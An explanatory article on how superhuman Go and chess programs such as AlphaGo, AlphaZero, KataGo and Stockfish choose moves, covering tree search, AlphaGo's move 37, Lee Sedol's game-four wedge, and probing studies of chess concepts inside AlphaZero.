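# Unfamiliar strengths and blind spots of superhuman chess and Go programs

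## How do Go and chess programs choose their moves?

Computers overtook the best human chess players around the end of the twentieth century. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Computers took longer to reach that level in Go, an older board game from East Asia. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. AlphaGo won the second game with the help of move 37, which expert commentators first took for a mistake. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that people who have learned one particular trick can consistently beat KataGo, a later program with much the same design. Both the unexpected move and the weakness result from how such programs choose their moves.

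Six programs supply most of the evidence.

| Program | Game | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | DeepMind's program of 2015–16, which learned first from human games and then from games against itself |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | Its successor of 2017, which learned without any human games |
| AlphaZero | Go, chess, shogi | DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero's method to three games (shogi is Japanese chess), also 2017 |
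| KataGo | Go | David Wu's open-source program of 2019, similar to AlphaZero but far cheaper to train |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | A volunteer project of 2018 that rebuilt AlphaZero for chess as open-source software |
| Stockfish | Chess | An open-source program of the older, search-heavy kind, since 2020 with a neural network inside |

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, with 361 points in all. Black starts. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (not diagonally) form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones. A lone stone away from the edge has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones.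 A group of twenty stones may have a dozen liberties or only one.

Whether a surrounded group survives depends on its eyes, the empty points it encloses. If a surrounded black group has only one eye, White can capture it by filling its outside liberties and then playing inside the eye. That last stone has no liberties when White plays it, but the rules remove enemy stones first, so the black group comes off the board and the white stone stays. If the group has two separate eyes, a white stone in either one captures nothing, because the other eye is still a liberty. The white stone would also have no liberties, and most rule sets forbid the move. White can never capture such a group, and players call it alive. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead.

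A surrounded group without two eyes usually dies, but it may still escape by capturing the stones around it. If those stones also lack two eyes, the two groups race to fill each other's liberties, and the one with more liberties usually wins. Players learn early to count liberties in these races.

In some Go positions, the two sides could capture and recapture a single stone endlessly. The superko rule prevents this by forbidding any play that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The player who has just lost the stone must therefore play elsewhere before recapturing, ideally making a threat that the opponent has to answer.

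A Go game ends when both players pass. A player scores one point for each intersection they occupy or surround (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*), and White typically receives an extra 7.5 points for moving second. Before scoring, human players normally agree which stones are dead and remove them without playing out the captures. AlphaGo Zero and KataGo trained under versions of the Tromp–Taylor rules, which were written for computers and score the board more or less as it stands.

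When Go players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones already on the board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone and 99 per cent against Pachi, even when those programs started with four handicap stones.

### The policy network and the value network

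Every position in chess and Go has a true result under perfect play, and in principle a computer could find it without any judgement by following every line to the end. But Silver and colleagues put chess at about 35 legal moves per position over some 80 moves, and Go at about 250 over some 150, which gives roughly 10¹²³ possible sequences in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go. A program therefore has to try only some of the moves and stop long before the end, which takes judgement. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Go as so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn from game records or from self-play.

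AlphaGo learned using neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples.

The policy network takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained the first version on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57 per cent of the time. A second version then played against earlier copies of itself, and training raised the probability of the winning side's moves. It beat the first version in more than 80 per cent of their games, yet the full program played better with the first version. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas training for wins narrows the choice to a single best one.

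The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so a network trained on whole games memorised the results and did badly on new positions. The team therefore generated 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each. The training counts a win by half a point the same as a win by a large margin. By this measure, a move that gives up points to make the win safer can be the right one, even if it looks careless to a spectator.

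### Self-play

AlphaGo Zero did away with the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, merged the two networks into one with two outputs, the move probabilities **p** and a value v, and started from random weights. Training then runs in a loop. In every position of a game against itself, the program carries out a tree search, which returns improved move probabilities **π**, and picks its move according to them. When the game ends, the result z (+1 or −1) goes into the record of each position. Training adjusts the weights to lower

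(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. A better network makes the next search better, and the better search gives the next round of training a better target. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

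The program learns only from positions reached in its own games. The designers add random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that the program also tries unusual moves, but types of position that neither side has reason to create remain rare in the training data.

### Tree search

The network's outputs are first guesses, and tree search turns them into a choice. The tree begins as the current position alone and grows by one position per visit:

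1. The search walks down from the current position, at each point taking the move with the highest score under the rule below, until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates that position once, which yields a value and a probability for each move from there.
3. The search carries the value back along its path, and updates the average value and the visit count of every move on the way.

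The rule is to take the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far behind the move, P the policy's probability for it, N the number of visits to the position, n the number of visits to the move, and c a constant, which Wu sets at 1.1 for KataGo. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The other term favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as n grows. At the opponent's turns the same rule applies with the values reversed. When the visits run out, the program plays the most visited move. The original AlphaGo also played each new position out to the end with fast, crude moves and mixed the result into the value; AlphaGo Zero dropped this.

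In an invented example, the policy gives a natural move P = 0.5 and a strange move P = 0.001. The natural move takes nearly all the visits and keeps an average value of 0.52, a 52 per cent chance of winning. The search starts the strange move at 0.35, since KataGo sets untried moves somewhat below the value of the position. With c = 1.1, the search first tries the strange move after about 25,000 total visits, when √N has lifted its score past the natural move's. If the network then values the resulting position at 0.60, the search tries the move again immediately and may well choose it. If the network values the position at 0.30, the search doesn't try the move again until after more than 160,000 total visits, even if the true value is 0.90. The same rule can therefore lead a program to find a winning move that no expert considered and to miss a refutation that an amateur would find.

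Visits per move are the usual measure of how far a program looks ahead. In training, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 visits per move and AlphaZero used 800. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with up to ten million.

### Classical chess programs and today's Stockfish

For decades, chess programs chose their moves differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish. Its scoring function added up features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a tuned weight. Its search used minimax, which assumes that each side picks the move with the best score for itself and passes the scores back up the tree. This is much closer to exhaustive search than AlphaZero's method, though no chess program examines every possible continuation. Alpha-beta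 pruning skips whatever cannot change the choice. For example, if one reply shows that a move loses a rook, and a safer move is available, the program doesn't need to examine the other replies. Rougher shortcuts reduce the search of unpromising moves. In endings with six pieces or fewer, and some with seven, Stockfish could look up the best move in a tablebase, a database of exhaustively computed results.

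Stockfish, which uses minimax search, examined 70 million positions a second, against 80,000 for AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax can carry the worst misjudgement in a branch up to the final decision, whereas AlphaZero averages over the branch, so errors tend to cancel. But errors cancel only when they point in different directions. If a network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same way, the average will be wrong too. Averaging can also hide one decisive reply among thirty harmless ones, because that reply barely changes the average until the search concentrates its visits on it.

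Today's Stockfish combines the two approaches. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to score positions. The design, which came from computer shogi, recalculates only what a move has changed, so it runs fast on an ordinary processor. By 2024 they had removed the handcrafted scoring function. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, examining millions of positions a second, and it chooses which moves to try first using rules of thumb rather than a policy network. The developers train the scoring network partly on data from Leela Chess Zero's self-play.

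### Elo ratings

Researchers compare programs, and federations compare people, by Elo ratings. If A has rating R(A) and B has rating R(B), then A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give 50 per cent, a lead of 100 points 64 per cent, 200 points 76 per cent, 400 points 91 per cent and 800 points 99 per cent. In Go, a lead of 230 points, or 79 per cent, corresponds roughly to one amateur grade.

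Elo ratings give an idea of how much search adds to a program's strength. Silver and colleagues rated the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and its network alone, which simply played the move it considered most probable, at 3,055. That is slightly below the 3,144 rating of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. In chess, draws make rating gaps smaller. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its 2017 match with Stockfish, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 points.

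A rating is a single number fitted to a player's results against past opponents. The formula cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a rating does not show how vulnerable a player is to an opponent designed specifically to beat that player.

### How an expert chooses

Silver and colleagues called AlphaGo's approach "perhaps closer to how humans play" because it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. This is a fair contrast with Deep Blue, but it overstates the similarity to people. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero examined nearly five million in the minute it had for each move against Stockfish, while no grandmaster examines even a thousand in that time.

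A human expert seriously considers only a handful of moves, using concepts to rule out the rest. Go players have names for the initiative (*sente*), good and bad shape, influence over open areas and the zigzag chase called a ladder, and they teach these concepts through proverbs and books. A professional can explain a move by saying that a group has only one eye and must run. Another professional can check that reason, dispute it, or apply it to a position that neither has seen before.

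A program like AlphaGo outputs a probability for each move, a chance of winning and the line of play it expects. Its weights may well encode something that corresponds to eyes or ladders, but nobody programmed it as a rule, and training does not guarantee that it holds for every form a group can take. A beginner who understands why two eyes keep a group alive can apply that reasoning to a group of any size and shape.

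## What did AlphaGo's move 37 and its one defeat show?

According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, Lee Sedol was sure he would beat AlphaGo and wondered only whether the score would be 5–0 or 4–1. He had looked through the five games it won against Fan Hui in October 2015 and had seen standard openings, cautious choices and visible errors. But AlphaGo had kept training in the five months since those games, and nobody outside DeepMind had seen the results.

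The match ran from 9 to 15 March 2016 in Seoul. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won four of the five games and lost the fourth to Lee. People remember the match mostly for two moves, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and Lee's move 78 in the fourth.

### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. On move 36, Lee placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. (Letters name the columns from the left, skipping I, and numbers name the rows from the bottom.) AlphaGo answered with move 37 at P10, diagonally below Lee's stone and one line nearer the centre. Go players call this a shoulder hit.

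A shoulder hit presses a stone down towards the edge. The defender usually crawls along underneath and takes territory, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. Players normally offer this trade against a stone on the third line, where the territory underneath is only two lines deep. The defender of a fourth-line stone can get three lines of territory, which players in 2016 conventionally considered too much to give up for a wall.

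Michael Redmond, a top-ranked (9-dan) American professional commentating on the live English broadcast, called the move creative and unique. Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP's *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) notes that he considered P7, three lines lower, a more normal choice. Fan Hui found the move odd at first and then beautiful. The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016) quotes him as telling Wired, "It's not a human move." An Younggil, a Korean 8-dan professional, was more measured, describing "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and calling Lee's answer "exquisite".

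Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo moved. After he came back, he spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply, about an eighth of his time for the whole game, according to the Wired report that Tsai (2016) quotes in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google’s AI Play Go*. He pushed up into the centre at P11 rather than crawling underneath. AlphaGo extended to O10, Lee jumped to N12, and AlphaGo then turned to the lower left.

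*AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) explains move 37 more convincingly than Wired's reporter, who thought the program was abandoning its stones in the lower half of the board. AlphaGo had already broken with custom at move 15, a small threat on the lower right that professionals usually save for much later and never make before extending along the bottom. It added the extension only at move 29. Kierulf credits move 37 with making the whole arrangement work, because the new stones stood six lines above the black stones at the bottom, and Black ended up with about ten points of territory there. A strong player could therefore explain the move's local purpose afterwards, even if very few would have found the move.

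Move 37 had some precedent. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread about the game, one player pointed to the high reducing moves of Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese professional famous for playing towards the centre.

### What "one in ten thousand" measures

Nearly every retelling of move 37 includes the claim that a human would have played it only one time in ten thousand. The figure comes from AlphaGo's makers. In a post written just after the match, Google attributed it to "our data" and gave the same odds for Lee's move 78.

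The policy network is the only part of AlphaGo that produces a number of this kind, and it had learned from about 160,000 online games between strong amateurs. The figure is therefore the network's estimate of how likely such a player would be to choose P10 in that position. It did not come from a survey of players, professional or otherwise. It also doesn't measure how good the move is, since the network gives equally small probabilities to moves that lose the game.

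The one-in-ten-thousand figure is also less extraordinary than it sounds. There were 325 empty points on the board at move 37. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the policy network gave 97 per cent of the probability to the ten most likely moves. The other 315 would share 3 per cent, an average of about one in 10,500 each. Any move that the network rates as unlikely gets odds of roughly this order, so the figure means little more than that move 37 wasn't among the moves strong amateurs play in that position.

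AlphaGo played move 37 even though its policy network had given the move a very low probability. Its tree search can still try such a move because it adds a bonus of c · P · √N / (1 + n) to a move's average value, where P is the policy's probability, N the visits to the position and n the visits to the move. With P = 0.0001 and, again as an illustration, c = 5, the bonus of an untried move is 0.05 after 10,000 visits to the position and 0.5 after 1,000,000. If values are chances of winning from 0 to 1, the smaller bonus is worth five percentage points, enough for the search to try the move if it starts close behind the favourite. The larger bonus would be enough for the search to try almost any move.

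However, the bonus only helps the move get its first few visits. One visit to the move halves the bonus, and after 10,000 visits to the move, out of a million to the position, it is only about 0.00005. From then on, the search keeps returning to the move only if the results are good, and AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, also concludes that the move must have had a very high value in the search to overcome such a low starting probability. Bailey adds that the search is partly random, so the same program might not have played P10 on every attempt.

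Human games taught AlphaGo to expect something else at move 37, and the evaluation of the positions that followed overruled them.

### Did move 37 win the game?

DeepMind now describes move 37 as if it decided the game. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), an essay by DeepMind's co-founder for the match's tenth anniversary, calls the move "decisive" because about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be just where AlphaGo needed it. When Hassabis met Lee again in Seoul that April, he called the move the "most incredible moment" of the match. The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026) describes it as the pivotal move that secured the victory.

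People who followed the game in 2016 saw a longer struggle. An Younggil thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame, and he singled out moves 151, 157 and 159 as brilliant. According to a viewer in the forum thread, the 9-dan professional Myungwan Kim could still find hardly anything that Lee had done wrong at about move 150. The American Go E-Journal reported that Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had been confident from the midway point (around move 105 of 211), when the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. Lee said that he had never felt in the lead, which puts the trouble before move 37 as much as after it.

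There is now better evidence of move 37's quality than anyone had at the time. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) used KataGo, a later open-source program, to analyse the game. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. Its design is close to AlphaGo's, so its analysis is not fully independent evidence, but KataGo is far stronger than the 2016 program and learned the game without AlphaGo's human examples.

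KataGo's agreement suggests that move 37 was good, but it doesn't show that the move decided the game. A move can only preserve or worsen the result its player would get under perfect play, so that result changes only when someone makes a mistake. To show that move 37 was decisive, one would have to show that Black's ordinary alternatives lost. AlphaGo found a sound and very unusual move in a game that it was probably going to win anyway.

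Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but move 37 changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said, in a statement that Google DeepMind still displays. Move 37 did come from calculating probabilities, so his remark is best read as a revised opinion of what such calculation can produce. Ten years later, in a statement printed with Hassabis's essay, Lee called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future". Hassabis's standard for "true creativity" is now higher than it might have been in 2016. He thinks a machine would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than a new strategy within it.

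### Moves that only looked slack

Move 167 of the same game seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators declared it a blatant mistake, but AlphaGo still won. An Younggil wondered afterwards whether a slack-looking move by AlphaGo was really "a declaration of victory".

AlphaGo played this way because its training counted all wins alike, whatever the margin. Suppose one move gives an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points, and another gives a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half. A player who wanted the biggest score would take the first. AlphaGo takes the second because it is more likely to win. Human professionals also play safe when they are ahead, but they judge safety largely by counting points, since a lead protects them against later mistakes, so a move that gives points back for no visible reason looks like an error to them.

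AlphaGo's winning margins are a very poor measure of its superiority. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the narrowest possible margin. Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player* reported Hassabis's explanation after the game that the program maximised its chances of winning, not its margin. It also won the other two games of the match. CWI's *AlphaGo*, an online archive of the program's games, describes a game from the same week in which five Chinese professionals played as a team against AlphaGo. Near the end they tried a tricky move that might have gained them a point or two. AlphaGo gave them much more than that, because it was so far ahead that the loss made no difference.

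### Lee's wedge in game four

By the fourth game Lee had already lost the match. He had White again, and the first eleven moves repeated those of the second game. He used a strategy that Go players call *amashi*, which means taking secure territory along the edges and in the corners, letting the opponent build a large area of influence, and invading it late. Redmond told Garlock (2016) in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Lee had been trying this since the second game without success. For most of the afternoon it didn't seem to be working this time either. AlphaGo led by roughly ten points, according to Go Magic, and some commentators had begun to expect Lee to lose.

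Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a white stone at L11 directly between black stones at K11 and M11. It combined several weaknesses in Black's centre, none of which had seemed to matter, into a single threat that the white stones there would break out. Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan professional who hadn't foreseen it, called it a "divine move".

AlphaGo replied at K10. Hassabis followed the program's output during the game and described it in tweets, which us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* reproduces. He wrote that move 79 was the mistake, but that AlphaGo came to "that realisation" only at around move 87. He explained that by "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which was around 70 per cent at move 79 and dived at move 87. AlphaGo made three moves in between, while it was still the clear favourite by its own estimate.

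After the estimate fell, AlphaGo made a series of very bad moves between moves 87 and 101, several of which destroyed possibilities it might have used later. Lee was ahead by move 92. An Younggil identified move 105 as the one that finally lost the game. AlphaGo played somewhat better in the later fighting but resigned after move 180, following a rule that it resigns when its estimated chance of winning drops below 20 per cent.

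David Ormerod, who reported on the match for the website Go Game Guru, regarded these moves as typical of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. The objective that produces slack moves in a won game is probably part of the cause. When every sensible move loses, the differences between their estimated chances become tiny. A crude threat that any competent player would answer can then rank highest, because the opponent fails to answer it in a few lines of the search. Such threats also delay the loss, sometimes beyond the point the search has reached. A professional in the same trouble would keep the position complicated, hold the threats in reserve and hope for an error. But some of AlphaGo's moves used up its own threats for nothing, which doesn't improve the odds against any opponent, so the objective can't be the whole explanation.

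### DeepMind's explanation and repair

After the game, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, spoke of "holes in its knowledge". Learning from self-play does not produce a list of what a program has failed to learn, and beSUCCESS reported Silver as saying that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". He said this was the reason for bringing the program to Korea.

Ormerod's more specific explanation was that tree search saves effort by neglecting moves that look irrelevant, and these can include a crucial line. Google's one-in-ten-thousand figure for move 78 fits this explanation well. A player in another forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, added that the search can normally reuse work from earlier turns, but would have had very little stored for a move it had rated so improbable.

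This explains why AlphaGo was unprepared for the wedge, but not why it replied as it did. Once Lee's stone was on the board, AlphaGo could devote its entire search to the new position, and it still chose K10, estimating its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. The search had missed something in the moves that followed. Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who had placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, gave a similar explanation in a talk in the Netherlands in June 2016. According to the account published by O'Reilly, he said that the policy network had not guided the search to the correct continuation. He also said that the team had since fixed the problem, and that the program would now answer move 78 correctly and keep Black's advantage.

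The repair dealt with the position that Lee had found, but it is harder to say whether it dealt with others like it. Around New Year 2017 an improved AlphaGo won all 60 of its fast online games, many of them against leading professionals, and in May it won all three games against Ke Jie. These results show that strong players couldn't find a weakness in the new version during those games. None of them had months to look for one, or a copy of the program to practise on.

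### Was move 78 sound?

The wedge almost certainly didn't work. On the day of the game, apetresc (2016) asked in a forum thread what happens if Black answers at L10 instead of K10. White's best result might then be a ko, a fight over recapturing a single stone, and Black had plenty of the threats that decide such fights. Redmond called the move "really brilliant" straight after the game, but by the next morning he had gone through the variations and was convinced that it didn't work.

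Later analyses support his second opinion. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead in the continuation, and Go Magic also says that Black was still winning comfortably after the move.

Move 37 was a good move that looked like a mistake. Lee's move 78, the other celebrated move of the match, had a refutation despite seeming inspired. Lee still deserves most of the credit for it, because he was behind and would have lost by a few points with quiet play. A player in that situation often does best with a move that wins unless the opponent finds one precise answer, especially if that answer is hard to find. AlphaGo had the time and computing power to look for the answer but didn't find it.

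Lee thought he had found two weaknesses, the German broadcaster DW reported. He said AlphaGo had more difficulty playing Black and responded badly to an unexpected move. The first may not be a weakness at all. White, which receives 7.5 extra points, won roughly three-quarters of the 50 games that DeepMind published of a later AlphaGo playing itself. AlphaGo probably did better with White because White has the advantage at its level of play. The second is a fair summary of game four, but Lee had also played unexpected moves in the first three games without this effect.

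Lee asked to take Black in the final game because a win with Black would be worth more. AlphaGo, playing White, soon seemed to collapse again. Commentators had found a strong continuation for White on the right side, but AlphaGo exchanged move 58 for 59 and let its whole group there die. Fan Hui, who wrote the commentary *Game 5* for DeepMind, checked the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. He concluded that AlphaGo wasn't confused, as it had been in game four, and that the dead stones were still useful. They helped make a profitable sequence work at the top of the board, and by move 68 the estimate was above 70 per cent. Lee then made a timid move at 79, which Fan blames on the comfort of Lee's unexpected gains, and never got back into the game.

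Others were more critical of AlphaGo. Hassabis said after the game that the program had made a "bad mistake" early on. Redmond guessed that it had overlooked a technique called the "tombstone squeeze", a long sequence that is hard to calculate from scratch but that human players learn to recognise as a pattern. Go Game Guru's reviewers thought these moves had given Lee the lead. AlphaGo's steady estimate of its winning chances doesn't show who was right, because it would have stayed steady whether the program had correctly counted on compensation elsewhere or had missed what it was losing. In game four, AlphaGo missed its mistake at move 79, and its estimate stayed at about 70 per cent.

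## What do self-taught programs know that experts did not, and can people learn it?

Unlike the version of AlphaGo that played move 37, AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so it had rediscovered whatever it had in common with human players by the end of its training.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what human players already knew. Silver and colleagues followed its games over three days of training. After three hours it played greedily for captures, as human beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups could live. After 70 hours it played a balanced game against itself, with several battles and a complicated ko, and White won by half a point.

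### Corner sequences and ladders

Go players usually start in the corners, where the edges of the board help enclose territory. Over the centuries, professionals have settled on standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, that give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues recorded when five of these first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's training games. The program played all five, but ended up preferring variations that no professional had known.

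AlphaGo Zero's most common corner sequence changed as it improved. After ten hours of training, it most often played a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played a version of the 3-3 invasion that professionals also used, and it later switched to a new variation.

The 3-3 invasion is the best-known case of professionals changing their minds because of a program. A stone on the 4-4 point, where the fourth lines from two edges cross, does not secure the corner. An opponent who plays at the 3-3 point, diagonally below it, can usually live there with a small territory, while the defender gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to advise waiting to invade until other stones had made the wall less useful. AlphaGo and its successors often invaded when the board was still nearly empty, and they skipped exchanges at the end of the textbook sequence that would have strengthened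 the wall. Professionals soon did the same. *PGD* (2022) analyses a large collection of professional games and finds that players' first 50 moves agreed with a program's choices far more often after 2016.

AlphaGo Zero was much slower to learn ladders, which people learn in their first few lessons. In a ladder, the attacker keeps reducing a group to one liberty, and the group keeps extending by one stone, in a zigzag across the board. If the group runs into the edge, it is captured. If it reaches a friendly stone, it escapes, and the attacker has a row of weak stones to defend. A person who has seen a few steps realises that the pattern repeats and can look along the diagonal to see what lies at the other end.

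Silver and colleagues were surprised that ladders came so late, and they don't explain it. One likely reason is that partly learning to read ladders is useless, because a player who reads ten moves correctly and the eleventh wrongly still loses the group. Even a rough idea of which groups live helps a player win more games, so training can improve that knowledge gradually. The network also combines information mainly from neighbouring points, while the stone that decides a ladder may be on the far side of the board.

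Self-play also led the program away from human habits. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict human moves. That network remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Facebook AI (2019) saw something similar in ELF OpenGo, its version of AlphaZero for Go. The program stopped getting better at predicting professional moves in the first tenth of its training, but it kept getting stronger. Facebook AI took this as further evidence that even the best professionals often choose inferior moves. Some of those moves surely are inferior, but many positions have several equally good moves, so a program that chooses a different move from a professional hasn't necessarily found a better one.

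A match between two programs provides stronger evidence. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master, which had won 60 online games against professionals, used the same algorithm and much the same network, but it also used human games and features that people had chosen. Human knowledge was therefore unnecessary at this level and may have been a handicap.

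### Sacrifices and edge pawns in chess

AlphaZero learned chess in the same way, and it won 155 games and lost six in its full-length match of 1,000 games with Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report that it too arrived at common human openings and familiar ideas about king safety and pawn structure. But it was unusually ready to give up material (pieces, counted by their conventional point values) for advantages that paid off only much later. In shogi, it sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board. Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, said this went against shogi theory and looked dangerous, but the program stayed in control.

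AlphaZero also tended to advance its rook's pawns, the ones at the left and right edges of the board, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). A rook's pawn that gets close to the enemy king takes squares away from it, often for the rest of the game. Beginners learn to leave these pawns alone in the opening and fight for the centre.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the same study, describes a sacrifice that a non-player can follow. AlphaZero calculated this sequence of moves but did not play it in a game. White has a bishop to bring out, and the natural move puts it on a good square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves it one square further, where Black can chase it away by pushing an edge pawn one square. The bishop then retreats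 to the square it could have reached in the first place, so White appears to have given Black a free move.

Black castles, which puts the king behind that pawn. After some captures in the centre, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players count a queen as nine points and a knight or bishop as three, so White has traded nine points for six. White has no quick checkmate to justify this and just goes on bringing out pieces. Yet White stands better, because the pawn's one-square advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

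Strong players found AlphaZero's chess familiar. Kasparov was pleased that its style was dynamic, "much like my own". The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of its games with Natasha Regan for a book, compared them to the "secret notebooks of some great player from the past". He thought traditional engines, by contrast, tended to play aimlessly when a position offered nothing concrete to calculate.

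### Three meanings of "inhuman"

When Fan Hui said that move 37 was not a human move, he could have meant that people don't play such moves, can't find them, or can't explain them. People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

The early 3-3 invasion was merely unfamiliar, since every strong Go player knew the move and could have tried it early. They had misjudged when to play it, and they changed their habits quickly once programs had shown good results with it. Advancing the rook's pawn in chess is similar, since players had always known it was legal and sometimes useful.

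The bishop's detour before the queen sacrifice is hard to find, even though every idea in it is in the chess books, including provoking a pawn move to weaken a king. The player has to see, before moving the bishop, that the position of one pawn will decide whether the queen sacrifice works four moves later. Once someone has pointed this out, it takes a few sentences to explain. Move 37 was both unfamiliar and hard to find, but commentators could explain its purpose soon afterwards.

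All of these moves can be explained. A move would be inexplicable only if nobody could give a reason for it, other than that the search had found it, that people could follow and use in other positions. The best candidates in chess are some tablebase moves, which no trained network produced. However, explaining a program's moves does not settle what the program knows, because people might be fitting their own reasons to moves that the network chose using concepts people don't have. To find out, researchers had to look inside the network.

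### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for human chess concepts in the program's network. The team, which included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to any position. For example, the function could be 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some concepts, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, and wrote another 116 themselves.

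AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 successive layers, each of which outputs a long list of numbers, z. For each concept and each layer, the team fitted a probe, a weighted sum of those numbers:

g(z) = w · z + b

For concepts that vary by degree, they chose the weights w to minimise

(g(z) − c)² + λ|w|

over 100,000 positions from human games. The second term, a penalty on the total size of the weights, forces the probe to rely on few of the numbers. Yes-or-no concepts got a slightly different formula. If the probe also predicts the concept well in new positions, the layer contains that information in a form that a simple sum can read off. The team repeated this for versions of the network saved throughout a million training steps. As a check, they fitted the same probes to the raw board and to an untrained network.

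AlphaZero's network contained many of the concepts, but the probes could not detect most of them well until about 32,000 training steps, after which their accuracy rose quickly. The network learned about material first, and king safety and mobility began to matter later. The piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from piece counts alone settled near those in beginners' books after 128,000 steps. The program's openings changed from nearly random to recognisable between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

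Kramnik compared games between different stages of the program before seeing these results and reached much the same conclusions. The version at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions and lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. The version at 64,000 was better mainly at judging attacks on the king.

AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed during training, though, while recorded human play became more varied over time. At the start of training, its network spread its probability evenly over all 20 legal first moves. By the end, the spread was equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Among humans, nearly everyone before 1800 opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and by the end of the twentieth century the variety was equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves. The comparison is loose, since AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner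 and the human database consists mostly of expert games.

AlphaZero's preferences also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained the program four times from different random starting weights. Two runs gave one reply about 90 per cent of the probability, and the other two gave the other reply nearly as much. Some of a program's unfamiliar preferences are therefore accidents of training, and anyone who had studied only one run might have concluded that AlphaZero had settled an old argument about the opening.

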